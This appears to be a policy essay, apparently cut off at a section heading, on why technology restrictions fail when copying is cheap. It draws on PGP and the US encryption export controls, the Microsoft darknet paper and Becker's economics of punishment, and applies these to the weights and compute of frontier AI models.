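# Cheap copying and small-scale use: why some technology restrictions fail, and whether frontier AI is different

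## What technology restrictions try to prevent, and what makes copying cheap

A technology restriction is a law, licence rule, court order or company policy meant to stop some people from having or using a technology. Governments have tried to restrict bomb-grade uranium, encryption software, file-sharing services, drones and, recently, the chips used to train artificial intelligence. Some restrictions have worked for decades, while others failed within a few years. A common explanation for the failures is that the technology was too easy to copy.

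Encryption software shows how easy copying can be. In 1993, United States law barred the export of programs like PGP, Phil Zimmermann's free program for encrypting messages. In *My Secret Life with Phil Zimmermann*, the writer Simson Garfinkel recounts that in March of that year he followed Zimmermann to a hotel room, where another man handed Garfinkel a floppy disk containing PGP and told him to copy the files onto his laptop. A Debian software archive lists one package of a slightly later version at 473 kilobytes, about a third of what a standard floppy disk holds.

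By contrast, training a frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability of its day, may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes the data centres that house such chips as covering up to several football fields and costing up to several billion dollars.

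This section examines the claim that restrictions fail when people can copy a technology for almost nothing and use it on a small scale without special equipment. PGP met both conditions. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan apply a version of this claim to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium and there is no easy way around that. They see no such physical bottleneck in AI, so they expect any attempt to stop its spread to erode constantly. Sastry and colleagues agree that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, but they are more hopeful because chips are physical objects and come from a very concentrated supply chain.

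Kapoor and Narayanan differ from Sastry and colleagues largely because they ask different questions. Kapoor and Narayanan ask whether a dangerous capability can be kept from spreading widely, while Sastry and colleagues are mostly concerned with who can build and run AI on an industrial scale. A restriction could do badly at containing a capability but tolerably at limiting who can operate at that scale.

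### The first copy and the next one

First-copy cost is the cost of making the first working instance of something, and copying cost is the cost of making each additional one. Zimmermann bore PGP's first-copy cost himself, and recalls missing five mortgage payments while he developed the program in the first half of 1991. Making another copy took a disk and a few minutes.

If the first copy costs F and each further copy costs c, then n working copies cost F + (n − 1)c. Suppose F is a million dollars. If c is one dollar, a thousand copies cost about $1,001,000, hardly more than the first alone. If c is half a million dollars, a thousand copies cost about $500 million, and most would-be owners drop out. Digital goods are the extreme case of a low c. *Bundling Information Goods*, an economics paper on how to price such goods, notes that digital copies are also indistinguishable from the originals.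 A tenth-generation copy of PGP encrypts exactly as well as the first, while a tenth-generation cassette tape sounds worse than the original.

A government can take advantage of a technology being hard to copy only if it has a control point. This is a supplier, material, machine or service that most users depend on and that the government can reach. Sastry and colleagues explain that chips make a good control point because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and because two people cannot use the same computing power at the same time. Neither is true of a file once it is public. Sastry and colleagues borrow the name "copy problem" for this, since taking a document off the website that first hosted it does nothing about the copies people have already downloaded. The first online postings of PGP also spread despite a "US only" tag. Zimmermann believed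 at the time that the tag controlled where the network sent them, but it was only advisory and had little effect.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, lists encryption as the only one of the four without controllable physical assets. Encryption does need hardware, but any personal computer would do, which seems to be why the study lists it this way. Hardware can serve as a control point only when a technology depends on a narrow range of it.

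### Weights, compute and open-weight models

Developers train a model by passing large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour and capture what it has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. Compute is the computing work needed to train and run a model, and the term can also refer to the chips that do it. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

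Some developers keep a model's weights on servers they control and let customers send in questions. The developer can withdraw access to a closed model like this. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight and removes the developer's server as a point of control. The host of a closed model can deliver a fix to every user at once, but nobody can recall all the downloaded copies of an open-weight model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). People have already modified many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards, according to an earlier update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Developers can embed watermarks or fingerprints in what they publish to trace models derived from it, but these are harder to maintain once the weights are out, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight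 AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

Frontier model weights, like PGP, are cheap to copy. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte. That is about two million times the size of the PGP package, but it still fits on an ordinary external drive and transfers over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours.

Running the weights is harder than copying them. Barnett thinks a single cluster of a few chips can run a frontier model, while Sastry and colleagues guessed in 2024 that it would take a few dozen. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws with AI, observes that users of open weights avoid the developer's access fee but must pay for their own compute, engineering, maintenance and checking. Developing a frontier model is enormously expensive, copying it costs almost nothing, and running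 it costs an amount in between, which most households can't afford but a small company probably can. PGP was cheap to copy and practical to use on a small scale from the day of its release, but with AI, practical small-scale use comes later than cheap copying.

### Three routes of spread

Copying information is the fastest way for a restricted technology to spread, and it is how PGP spread. Two other ways don't require a copy of the original.

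One route is to build a small version from ordinary parts. A drone can't be copied like a file, but a hobbyist can assemble one from motors, a battery and a flight controller, which shops sell for many purposes. Similarly, a gene-editing kit lets people do a simple laboratory exercise at home. This route is limited by the supply of parts and by tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not convey. Kapoor and Narayanan rest much of their argument about biological weapons on these limits. An attacker who has the information still has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and apply know-how, and a government can intervene at those steps.

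Small-scale building can also become easier over time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a writer on AI policy, imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking every year. Inspectors would at first monitor large stockpiles and enrichment plants, but would eventually have to monitor anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, but Toner thinks AI does, and that a task that first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

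The remaining route is to develop the technology independently. Vermeer recounts that the ideas behind the internet's basic protocols arose separately between 1961 and 1967 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, RAND and a British government laboratory. Secrecy does little to prevent this. Vermeer remarks that dedicated research could always have led to nuclear weapons, even without theft or espionage. A shortage of equipment is a greater obstacle. The methods behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, were not very secret, so access to chips determined who reproduced it first. According to Sastry and colleagues, the first groups to succeed were rich in compute or had large grants from those who were.

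A rule that blocks one way of spreading a technology may leave another open. American law forbade exporting the encryption program PGP as software but allowed exporting a printed book containing its full source code, which people abroad could scan and turn back into software.

### Three aims

Restrictions also differ in their aims. Some try to keep anyone from building a technology in the first place, either permanently or for a time. In the 1970s, for example, biologists voluntarily halted certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they understood the hazards better. Other restrictions try to stop a technology from spreading beyond the people who already have it. Still others allow people to have the technology but try to prevent harmful use.

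An American bill shows the difference between restricting the spread of information and restricting its use. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a measure whose first draft, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Enforcing that draft would have meant tracking down every copy of every manual. The version Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime with their instructions, so the number of copies in circulation hardly matters to its enforcement.

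Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, similarly separate efforts to affect which AI systems people develop and how those systems diffuse from efforts to reduce the harm from a given level of diffusion. The second category is broader than rules on use because it includes defences that restrict nobody, such as better software security.

Cheap copying mainly affects the middle aim. Until someone has made a first instance, there is nothing to copy, so c is irrelevant and the builder faces all of F. This is the core of Barnett's case for acting before training. To stop a model from being built, a government has to monitor clusters of many thousands of chips, but once the model exists, it has to monitor every cluster of a few chips that could run it. Deleting the model doesn't solve this, because ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on many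 chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that all of them are gone. Barnett therefore rates the development of a catastrophically dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse, and losing track of existing chips only "difficult". These ratings are the judgement of one researcher at an institute that has long warned of extinction by AI, and he offers no measurements to support them, but the difference in hardware between training and running a model doesn't depend on them.

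The separation is imperfect. Cheap copies of research papers and code lower the first-copy cost for the next developer. Private copies also make harmful use harder to detect, though they do not make it legal.

A rule can therefore fail to stop a technology from spreading and still slow progress at the frontier. Toner distinguishes "frontier targets", the most advanced systems at a given time, from "fixed-capability targets", such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The cost of reaching the frontier keeps rising, while the cost of matching any fixed capability falls steeply after someone first achieves it. She thinks export controls on chips are useless for keeping eight processors out of somebody's basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many organisations can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips in a world-class cluster. Judging the controls by what people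 run in basements would make them look like a failure, but would show little about whether they slowed the leading developers.

### What counts as failure

Vermeer defines a governance failure as an outcome that people broadly consider adverse and that results from a breach of existing controls. This definition suits historical accounts, but it doesn't measure how large a failure is, and it leaves out the harm a rule does when everyone obeys it. Three measures are more useful: the share of targeted users who get the technology anyway, how many months the rule delays them, and the burden it places on both evaders and everyone else.

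A single number can't capture how well a technology restriction worked. For example, Vermeer concludes that encryption controls eroded but very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption. Motivated users, who may have worried the security agencies most, got it anyway. There is also some evidence that American software firms lost market share to foreign competitors, and the weakened "export-grade" encryption that the rules encouraged left security holes that outlasted the rules.

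The share of people who can get around a restriction before it fails depends on the harm they could do. A record company can tolerate one listener in twenty copying its music, but a restriction on a weapon that a single user could turn on a city has failed if one person in twenty can get it. Whether a single leak is enough to spread the weapon that widely is a theoretical question.

Estimates of delay also need careful interpretation. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between frontier and publicly available AI capabilities at a few months at most, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the lead of closed models over open ones at less than a year. Neither figure measures the effect of a restriction, because companies also keep their weights private to make money. Some gap would exist without any rule, so only the extra months count as the rule's effect. Those months do very little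 good unless people use them to prepare. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, during which hospitals can patch their computers and DNA suppliers can start screening orders.

### The kinds of evidence

No single method measures all three quantities, and the available records differ by technology. Encryption and file sharing have a long record of laws, lawsuits and releases. It shows who got around a rule, when and how, but not what would have happened without the rule. Natural experiments come closer to showing that, by comparing people affected by a real event, such as a new law or the closure of a website, with people who weren't. Economists have used them to estimate how anti-piracy enforcement changed copying and sales, but these studies usually cover one event and a short period.

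Drone registers count the owners who complied but give almost no information about those who didn't. In gene editing, researchers can test the limits directly by giving kits to beginners or by placing suspicious orders to see which suppliers ship them. These trials are small, but they measure skill and control points without guesswork. Nuclear material, drug precursors and home-made guns provide cases where controls worked or partly worked, which a study needs if it is to show more than that some controls fail.

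The evidence for AI is newer. Supply-chain data help researchers estimate the cost of the first copy, and trend measurements help them estimate how quickly that cost falls. Release dates show how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Researchers can also compare the periods before and after export controls and other recent policies, but only over a few years in which chips, algorithms and budgets were also changing.

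## Theory: why one leak can defeat a restriction, and when it does not

A secret is more likely to leak when more people hold it. Suppose N people or organisations hold a restricted file, and each has probability p of leaking it in a given year, through theft, carelessness or a deliberate choice. If these risks are independent, the chance that nobody leaks it that year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

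Suppose p is 0.1%, so that a holder keeps the file safe for a thousand years on average. With 5 holders, the chance of a leak within the year is about 0.5%. It reaches 50% with 693 holders and exceeds 99.99% with 10,000. Extra years have the same effect as extra holders. Five organisations guarding a file for twenty years face a leak risk of about 10%, the same as a hundred organisations guarding it for one year.

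Better security lowers p, but p has to fall enormously to offset a large number of holders. For 10,000 holders to have the same yearly risk as 5 holders, p would have to fall from one in a thousand to one in two million.

Real holders can share weaknesses, and some are more careful than others. If they all rely on the same safeguard, one flaw can expose every copy at once, so for a given p, leaks are rarer than the formula suggests but larger. Averages can also mislead, because one holder may account for most of the risk. If four of the five holders are as careful as before and the fifth has a 10% chance of leaking each year, the group's risk is just over 10%, and further care by the other four hardly changes it.

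### What a leak is worth

After a leak, nobody else has to pay the first-copy cost, and the remaining costs are close to nothing for a small file, so one leak can supply the whole world. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2002) called this "break once, infringe anywhere" and argued that if people can share files freely, a copy-prevention system has to be perfect, because one uncontained copy is enough for everyone who wants it.

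Now suppose that the restricted item is a machine containing a scarce material. If 10,000 people own one and thieves take 0.1% of the machines each year, they get about ten. They can't turn those ten into a thousand without more of the material. With a file, the first of ten leaks would do nearly all the damage.

Restrictions on information can still work when few people hold it. Vermeer counts government classification and intellectual property law among the critical tools for governing things without physical form, although he considers such tools often necessary but not sufficient. A classified document may have only a few dozen readers, whom the government has vetted and can punish, whereas a widely sold film has millions of unvetted owners.

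### The darknet argument

In 2002 four Microsoft engineers worked out what cheap copying meant for sellers of music, films and software. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, use the word "darknet" for all the ways in which people share digital content, from peer-to-peer networks to discs that friends hand to one another. They make three assumptions:

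- Some fraction of users will have any widely distributed work in a form that they can copy.
- Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
- Fast connections link users to one another.

The assumption about a fraction of users applies the leak formula with a very large N. By "widely distributed," Biddle and colleagues mean sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and they explicitly exclude military, industrial and personal secrets. Within that scope, they conclude that every copy-protection system will leak, because some expert will break it or the work will get out before anyone applies the protection.

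The effect of a leak depends on the network. Even sophisticated protection would be useless if the network could carry a work instantly to everyone who wanted it, but weak protection would be highly effective if the network consisted of isolated groups of friends, because each group would need its own leak. If p is 0.1%, a group of fifty people has only about a 5% chance of a leak each year. Biddle and colleagues therefore thought that the strength of the protection may matter less than whether users can search one global index of files. They also thought that the index was the only part of the system that legal action could disable, since storage, connections and playing devices would keep improving for other reasons. They expected that even without an index, a few enthusiasts who belonged to several groups would carry popular works between them.

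Most users still had telephone modems then. Connections have since become far faster, and popular works still leak. But the assumption that people will copy anything they want if they can now holds less well. Subscription services offer huge music catalogues for a monthly fee, and many people who could copy a song no longer bother. Biddle and colleagues partly anticipated this. They observed that people had to be very determined or price-sensitive to download a film when they could rent it for a few dollars, and they advised sellers to compete on convenience and low cost. Stronger copy protection could even backfire, because a song that plays on only three devices is worth less to an honest buyer than an unrestricted copy.

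Muffett extends the leak argument to AI in *"Securing Model Weights" Considered Pointless*. He thinks efforts to protect model weights will fail as the controls on Unix, cryptography and copied films did. When he began working with the Unix operating system in 1985, AT&T licensed its source code to universities under severe legal restrictions, which they largely ignored. But Unix source code had many holders (a large N) because many universities needed it for research, while a closed model may have one corporate holder. Muffett also dismisses as useless the advice to keep weights on fewer systems and let fewer people near them, though both steps reduce N. He credits Linux, rather than the leaked code, with ending Unix's dominance. Other programmers wrote Linux as a free replacement, and it didn't become a credible one until about 1995. The Unix story is therefore better evidence that competitors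 eventually build their own version than that one leak is enough to defeat a restriction.

### Punishing millions of small users

A government that can't recall the copies can still threaten the people who make them. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, gives the standard economic account of how such threats work. A person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Let Y be the gain from the offence, f the penalty in money terms, and q the probability of conviction. The expected utility is then

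qU(Y − f) + (1 − q)U(Y),

where U measures how much the person values a given income. For somebody indifferent to risk, this comes down to Y − qf. The expected penalty is qf, the probability of being caught times the penalty.

Legislators can set the punishment, f, but they can't simply choose the probability of conviction, q. Becker approximates the output of police and courts by the number of convictions, which equals q times the number of offences. If the courts can handle only a fixed number of convictions, q must fall as offences increase. Suppose they can handle 1,000 a year. With 2,000 offences, q is 50%, and a $10,000 fine means an expected penalty of $5,000. With ten million offences, q is 0.01%, and the expected penalty is one dollar. A lower expected penalty can also attract more offenders, which reduces q further.

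Hiring more police is expensive. By Becker's figures, American authorities spent about $2,000 for each person they arrested for seven major felonies in 1965. At that rate, a million arrests would have cost $2 billion, when the country spent a little over $3 billion on all its police and courts.

In the example, restoring the $5,000 expected penalty by raising the fine alone would take a fine of $50 million, which almost nobody could pay. In Becker's model, if offenders are indifferent to risk, the best policy is to catch very few people and punish them very heavily, because convictions cost money and a larger fine does not. But the crime studies that Becker cites found that offences usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment.

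Becker's arithmetic is discouraging only for rules that must reach every user separately, so a better option is to pursue a smaller group. On Gnutella, an early peer-to-peer network, a tiny fraction of the computers supplied most of the files, according to measurements that Biddle and colleagues cite. The owners of those computers were not anonymous, so lawyers had a manageable number of targets. Companies are even easier to pursue, because most try to stay within the law and their managers can order an employee's file server off the network.

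A government can also make the lawful choice more attractive. In Becker's model, the number of offences people commit depends partly on the income they could earn legally. A cheap music service reduces copying in a similar way, without any change in q or f.

### Telling forbidden uses from permitted ones

Punishment and inspection both require someone to recognise a violation. Arms control negotiators have long struggled with this, because almost all military technology has civilian uses. Political scientists describe such dual-use technology by its distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and its integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

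A technology is hardest to control by agreement when distinguishability is low and integration is high, because inspectors have to look closely and a close look reveals too much. For example, inspectors who visit a commercial drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones may also learn the factory's trade secrets and the weaknesses of the country's military drones.

A restriction is manageable when a technology has only one of two problems: its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, or it is used widely. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so outsiders can't judge its purpose from a distance. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military and industrial activity, and states have accepted intrusive inspections of them. Navies and merchants use ships everywhere, but a battleship's guns and armour distinguish it from a merchant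 ship. Each side's intelligence services could watch the other's shipyards, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspections.

Satellites came to have both problems. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. By the 1970s, armed forces and businesses relied on satellites for many purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989, and failed each time. The two governments signed agreements on missiles during those years, so hostility between them can't fully explain the failures.

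Military and civilian versions of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. In 1964 an American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed partly because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, the space rockets had grown larger, and American analysts could easily distinguish them. The two countries then agreed on limits without on-site inspections. Relations had also improved, so the change in rockets may only partly explain the agreement.

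By this reasoning, AI software is a poor candidate for an arms control treaty. Military and civilian systems may look alike until someone examines their inner workings, which states will hesitate to show a rival. Rules on what states do with AI would avoid some of this difficulty, but they take effect only after someone has done harm. But the theory covers whole weapons and the vehicles that carry them, not components such as microprocessors, so it doesn't settle whether governments can control chips.

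### Which technologies reach small groups

Treaties bind states, but small groups can also acquire a technology if it is cheap enough. Cronin (2020), in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, distinguishes closed from open innovation. Nuclear weapons, battleships and jet fighters came from closed programmes. They were expensive and rare, they required specialised expertise, and governments tracked where they went. Open innovation is commercial. Companies want as many customers as possible, so they design drones and software that people can use without understanding how they work.

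Cronin developed the idea in her book *Power to the People*, which Law, Avant and colleagues (2021) review in *Roundtable XII-14*. She argues that violent groups adopt technologies that are accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and useful for many purposes. Her main historical cases are dynamite and the AK-47 rifle.

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite and built factories around the world to keep control of the business, but competitors soon sold as many as 125 varieties. Governments hesitated to regulate a product that railways and mines depended on. Although the recipe spread freely, bombers still needed a supply of the explosive. A review in the online magazine War on the Rocks reports that, of 1,291 bombings Cronin examined, the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This pattern is only suggestive, because factories may have stood near cities that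 bombers would have attacked anyway, but it fits the view that physical supply limits the use of a technology after the information has spread.

The AK-47 fits Cronin's criteria less well. The Soviet army adopted it in 1948 and kept it secret, and Moscow did not export it even to its North Korean allies during the Korean War. The rifle first appeared abroad in 1956. Nikita Khrushchev then used it to win friends and earn money, and within a few years China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were making it. The rifle had been simple and portable all along, so it spread when it did because Soviet policy changed. Cronin's criteria seem more useful for identifying which technologies could spread than for predicting when they will.

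The choice of cases also limits how well Cronin's criteria can forecast. Both weapons spread, so they can't show how many cheap, simple and portable technologies violent groups ignored. In the roundtable by Law and colleagues, Deborah Avant objects that almost all the criteria also describe technologies that do a great deal of good. A government that restricted every technology that met Cronin's criteria would restrict a large part of ordinary commerce.

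### Skill, convenience and defaults

The leak formula gives the chance that a copy becomes available, but not how many people can use it or will want to.

A leak can spread a capability much less widely when using it requires tacit knowledge. Cronin recounts that Germany was technically ahead of Britain in radar when the Second World War began but failed to use it effectively, while the British built it into every part of their air defence. A stolen blueprint would not have given Germany that organisation. If a million people download instructions and one in ten thousand has the skill to follow them, the leak has created a hundred capable users.

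Software can remove this obstacle, because one expert can do the difficult part for everybody. Breaking the encryption on DVDs took skill, but the people who did it put their method into a program that later users only had to run. The code spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts. The need for tacit knowledge therefore protects a restriction best where every user has to do the work by hand, as in much laboratory biology.

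Even a free copy takes time to find, and it may be faulty or carry a virus. A person will evade a restriction only if the gain, minus this trouble and the expected penalty, is greater than what the lawful option offers. Inconvenience can also work against a restriction. Software companies that made customers plug in a small device to prove they had paid lost sales to rivals that didn't require one.

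Many people never make the comparison, because they leave their devices and programs as they came. A flight limit in a drone's standard software can restrain most owners even if any of them could remove it. But defaults mainly stop casual users, so they work better for something like music copying, where the harm adds up over millions of people, than against a few people determined to cause harm. Even casual users may escape a default once someone else has done the work. If someone publishes an open-weight model with its safeguards already removed, later users who download that version get a model without those safeguards by default.

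### Conditions that predict failure or success

Researchers can check most of the relevant conditions before a restriction takes effect.

| What to look at | Failure is likelier if | Success is likelier if |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of a usable copy | thousands of anonymous people have one | a few known organisations have one |
| Cost of another copy | it is close to zero | it includes scarce material |
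| Requirements for use | an ordinary computer or common parts will do | users need special equipment or practised skill |
| Routes between users | anyone can search and download | copies stay within small, separate groups |
| Targets for enforcement | the rule must reach millions of users | a few suppliers serve most users |
| Lawful alternative | it is missing, costly or awkward | it is cheap and convenient |
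| Forbidden use | it looks like ordinary use | outsiders can recognise it |

One leak is enough to defeat a restriction only if copying is cheap and use is easy. A large number of holders makes a leak nearly certain, but if copying or use takes substantial resources, the leak helps only those who have them. The other conditions mostly affect how quickly copies spread and how many people bother to get one. Under any of these conditions, a capable developer can still build the technology without a leak.

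It would count against the theory if a restriction kept most of its targets from getting a technology that thousands of people held and anyone could copy and use. So would a single leak that made a technology common even though every new instance needed a scarce material. Closed frontier models have few holders, but their weights are cheap to copy, so the theory predicts that leaks will be rare and very hard to reverse.

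## Historical record: United States export controls on encryption

For decades the United States government kept encryption devices, and later encryption programs, on the Munitions List, which also covers tanks and missiles. Companies needed a licence from the State Department to sell them abroad, but Americans could buy and use any encryption they liked at home. The government wanted to protect signals intelligence, the interception of foreign communications, which is much harder when the messages are encrypted.

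The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of an official study of encryption policy, describes delaying the spread of strong encryption abroad as one main purpose of the controls. It reports that senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to listen in would shrink in the long run. The other purpose was to monitor the industry. A company that applied for a licence had to explain its product in detail, and the outcome influenced which products reached the world market. The controls should therefore be judged by how long they delayed the spread of strong encryption and what harm the delay did.

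### The 40-bit limit

Until 1983 every export of encryption needed its own licence. The government then relaxed the rules in steps. It let banks have strong encryption for moving money, because it wanted the financial system to be safe. In 1992, under an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, it began applying the Commerce Department's looser rules to exports of mass-market software that used one of two approved ciphers with 40-bit keys. The State Department tested each product by sending the maker some data and a key, and the product qualified if it produced the expected encrypted text. The National Research Council found no analysis behind the number 40 and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

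A key is a string of 0s and 1s, called bits, that a program uses to scramble and unscramble a message. Someone who has the scrambled message and knows the method can try every key until one produces readable text. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long to find this way as a 40-bit key.

In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, took up a public challenge to read an order form that Netscape's web browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. Using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, he found the key in eight days, after trying a little over half the possible keys. In January 1996, an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same in eight days on a single graphics computer that cost $83,000.

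The next step up was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher that the federal government had adopted in 1977. Officials claimed that breaking one DES message would take months on a multimillion-dollar network of computers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, set out to disprove them. It spent less than $250,000 on a machine that connected an ordinary personal computer to a large array of custom chips. In July 1998 the machine found a DES key in 56 hours. EFF put its speed at more than 88 billion keys a second. At that rate, it had searched about a quarter of the possible keys and would have needed about nine and a half days to try them all. In January 1999 a worldwide team used the machine to help find another DES key in nearly 23 hours, according to EFF (1999).

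These are the times needed to try every key at the speeds of the student's computer and EFF's machine. EFF's chips could search only for DES keys, so the machine's times for 40-bit and 128-bit keys are illustrative.

| Key length | Number of keys | Student's computer, 1996 | EFF's machine, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2,750 years | 9.5 days |
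| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.3 × 10^25 years | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

Many outside observers assumed that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, could easily break any encryption it allowed to be exported. By 1996 a student could break it too, because computers had become faster while the export limit had not changed. Foreign customers could see that the exportable versions of American products were weak.

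### PGP and the printed book

PGP was far above the limit. From 1992 it used a Swiss cipher with 128-bit keys, so American law forbade the export of a program whose central component came from Europe. Zimmermann had released the first version in 1991 by giving floppy disks to people who put it on electronic bulletin boards, according to *The Problem With Prohibitions on Electronic Contraband Like 3D-Printed Gun Designs*, an opinion article in Reason. Federal prosecutors began investigating in 1993 whether he had illegally exported a munition, and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The article suggests that his status as a folk hero may have helped him, as may the fact that PGP was already circulating.

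Programmers used the law's exemption for printed books. MIT Press published PGP's source code in 1995, and two years later volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and corrected the scanning errors, which gave people outside the United States a working program that nobody had illegally exported. EFF also published the chip designs for its DES machine only on paper, because posting them on the internet might have been a crime.

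Companies had other lawful ways around the controls. The National Research Council points out that an American firm could sell a product without encryption, along with its source code, to a friendly foreign firm, which could then add encryption and resell it. RSA Data Security, an American encryption company, announced that it would help pay for Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software, which might be stronger than anything RSA could easily export. The government did close one such gap by treating a program as a munition if it had a socket, a place where the user could plug in encryption from elsewhere, even if the program itself contained no encryption.

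### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed strong encryption that the government could still decrypt. Its Clipper chip, meant for telephones and other devices, used an 80-bit key. Each chip also had its own secret number. Two government agencies would each hold half of that number and release the halves to investigators with legal authority for a wiretap.

Clipper's main weakness as a restriction was that it was voluntary. A criminal could use PGP instead, and a foreign buyer had little reason to choose a telephone that American officials could listen to. The design also had a flaw. Each Clipper conversation began with a block of data that identified the chip whose secret number investigators needed to request, and the receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a 16-bit check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could feed the chip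 random blocks until one passed. This took about 65,000 tries on average, because the check had 2^16 possible values, and gave the user strong encryption that the agencies could not unlock. Civil liberties groups and technology companies also opposed the chip, and the administration had given it up by 1996.

The administration continued to promote key recovery, which would let someone other than the user obtain the encryption key, but now did so through export rules. In late 1996, the President transferred control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, companies could now export 56-bit software if they submitted a plan for products with recovery features. The administration was using access to foreign markets to influence what firms built at home. According to the Congressional Research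 Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, it freed most 56-bit products for export in 1998 and scaled back its recovery requirements.

### Bernstein and Junger

The courts had meanwhile taken up whether a program is speech. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he would need to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal district judge in California ruled in 1996 that the licensing scheme violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A three-judge appeal panel agreed in May 1999. The appeal court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

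Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on the web for his course on computers and the law. He sued and lost in the district court, but in April 2000 a federal appeals court reversed that decision and sent the case back. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Neither lawsuit produced a final order that ended the controls. Both concerned source code that people can read, so they leave open whether the weights of an AI model would count as protected speech.

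### Two counts of foreign products

The argument over the controls depended partly on whether foreigners could buy good encryption from suppliers outside the United States. To find out, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted foreign products for *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export*. They started from a database that the security company Trusted Information Systems had kept since 1993, then posted a call for information on specialist mailing lists, went through trade magazines and searched the web. They found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than the database had held in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES.

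Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the controls, paid for part of the research, and two of the five researchers worked for Network Associates, which by then sold PGP. This is a reason for caution about the framing, but less so about the list itself, because anyone could look up the products it names. An older problem is that the entries may describe products poorly. When the National Research Council examined the database in 1995 and 1996, the company had obtained fewer than one in ten of the products. The committee could see from the brochures and manuals alone that some were badly designed. One British program accepted a key one character long, and a manual for another foreign product suggested that a user named Bill might choose "billbum". The committee doubted that specialist American products were any better on average.

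Seventeen years later, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*. They asked the more than 250,000 readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter to submit products, received about 600, and added others from Wikipedia, app stores and the code-sharing site GitHub. The final list had 865 products from 55 countries, including 546 products from outside the United States. Of these foreign products, 44% were free and 34% were open source, meaning that anyone could read and copy the code. Very few products from the 1999 survey were still on the list.

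The two teams used different methods and neither claimed a complete list, so the fall from 805 to 546 foreign products does not show that foreign encryption was shrinking. Schneier and colleagues have weaker support for their claim that the 1999 survey showed the controls had done nothing to reduce availability abroad, because a count of existing products cannot show how many would have existed without the controls. The count also does not measure how many people used each product, since a program with ten users and a browser with ten million each count as one.

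Both surveys are good evidence that a determined foreigner could get strong encryption. Development of some products could also move from one country to another. When the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk-encryption program, stopped work in 2014, other people continued versions of it in France, Germany and Tanzania.

### What the controls delayed

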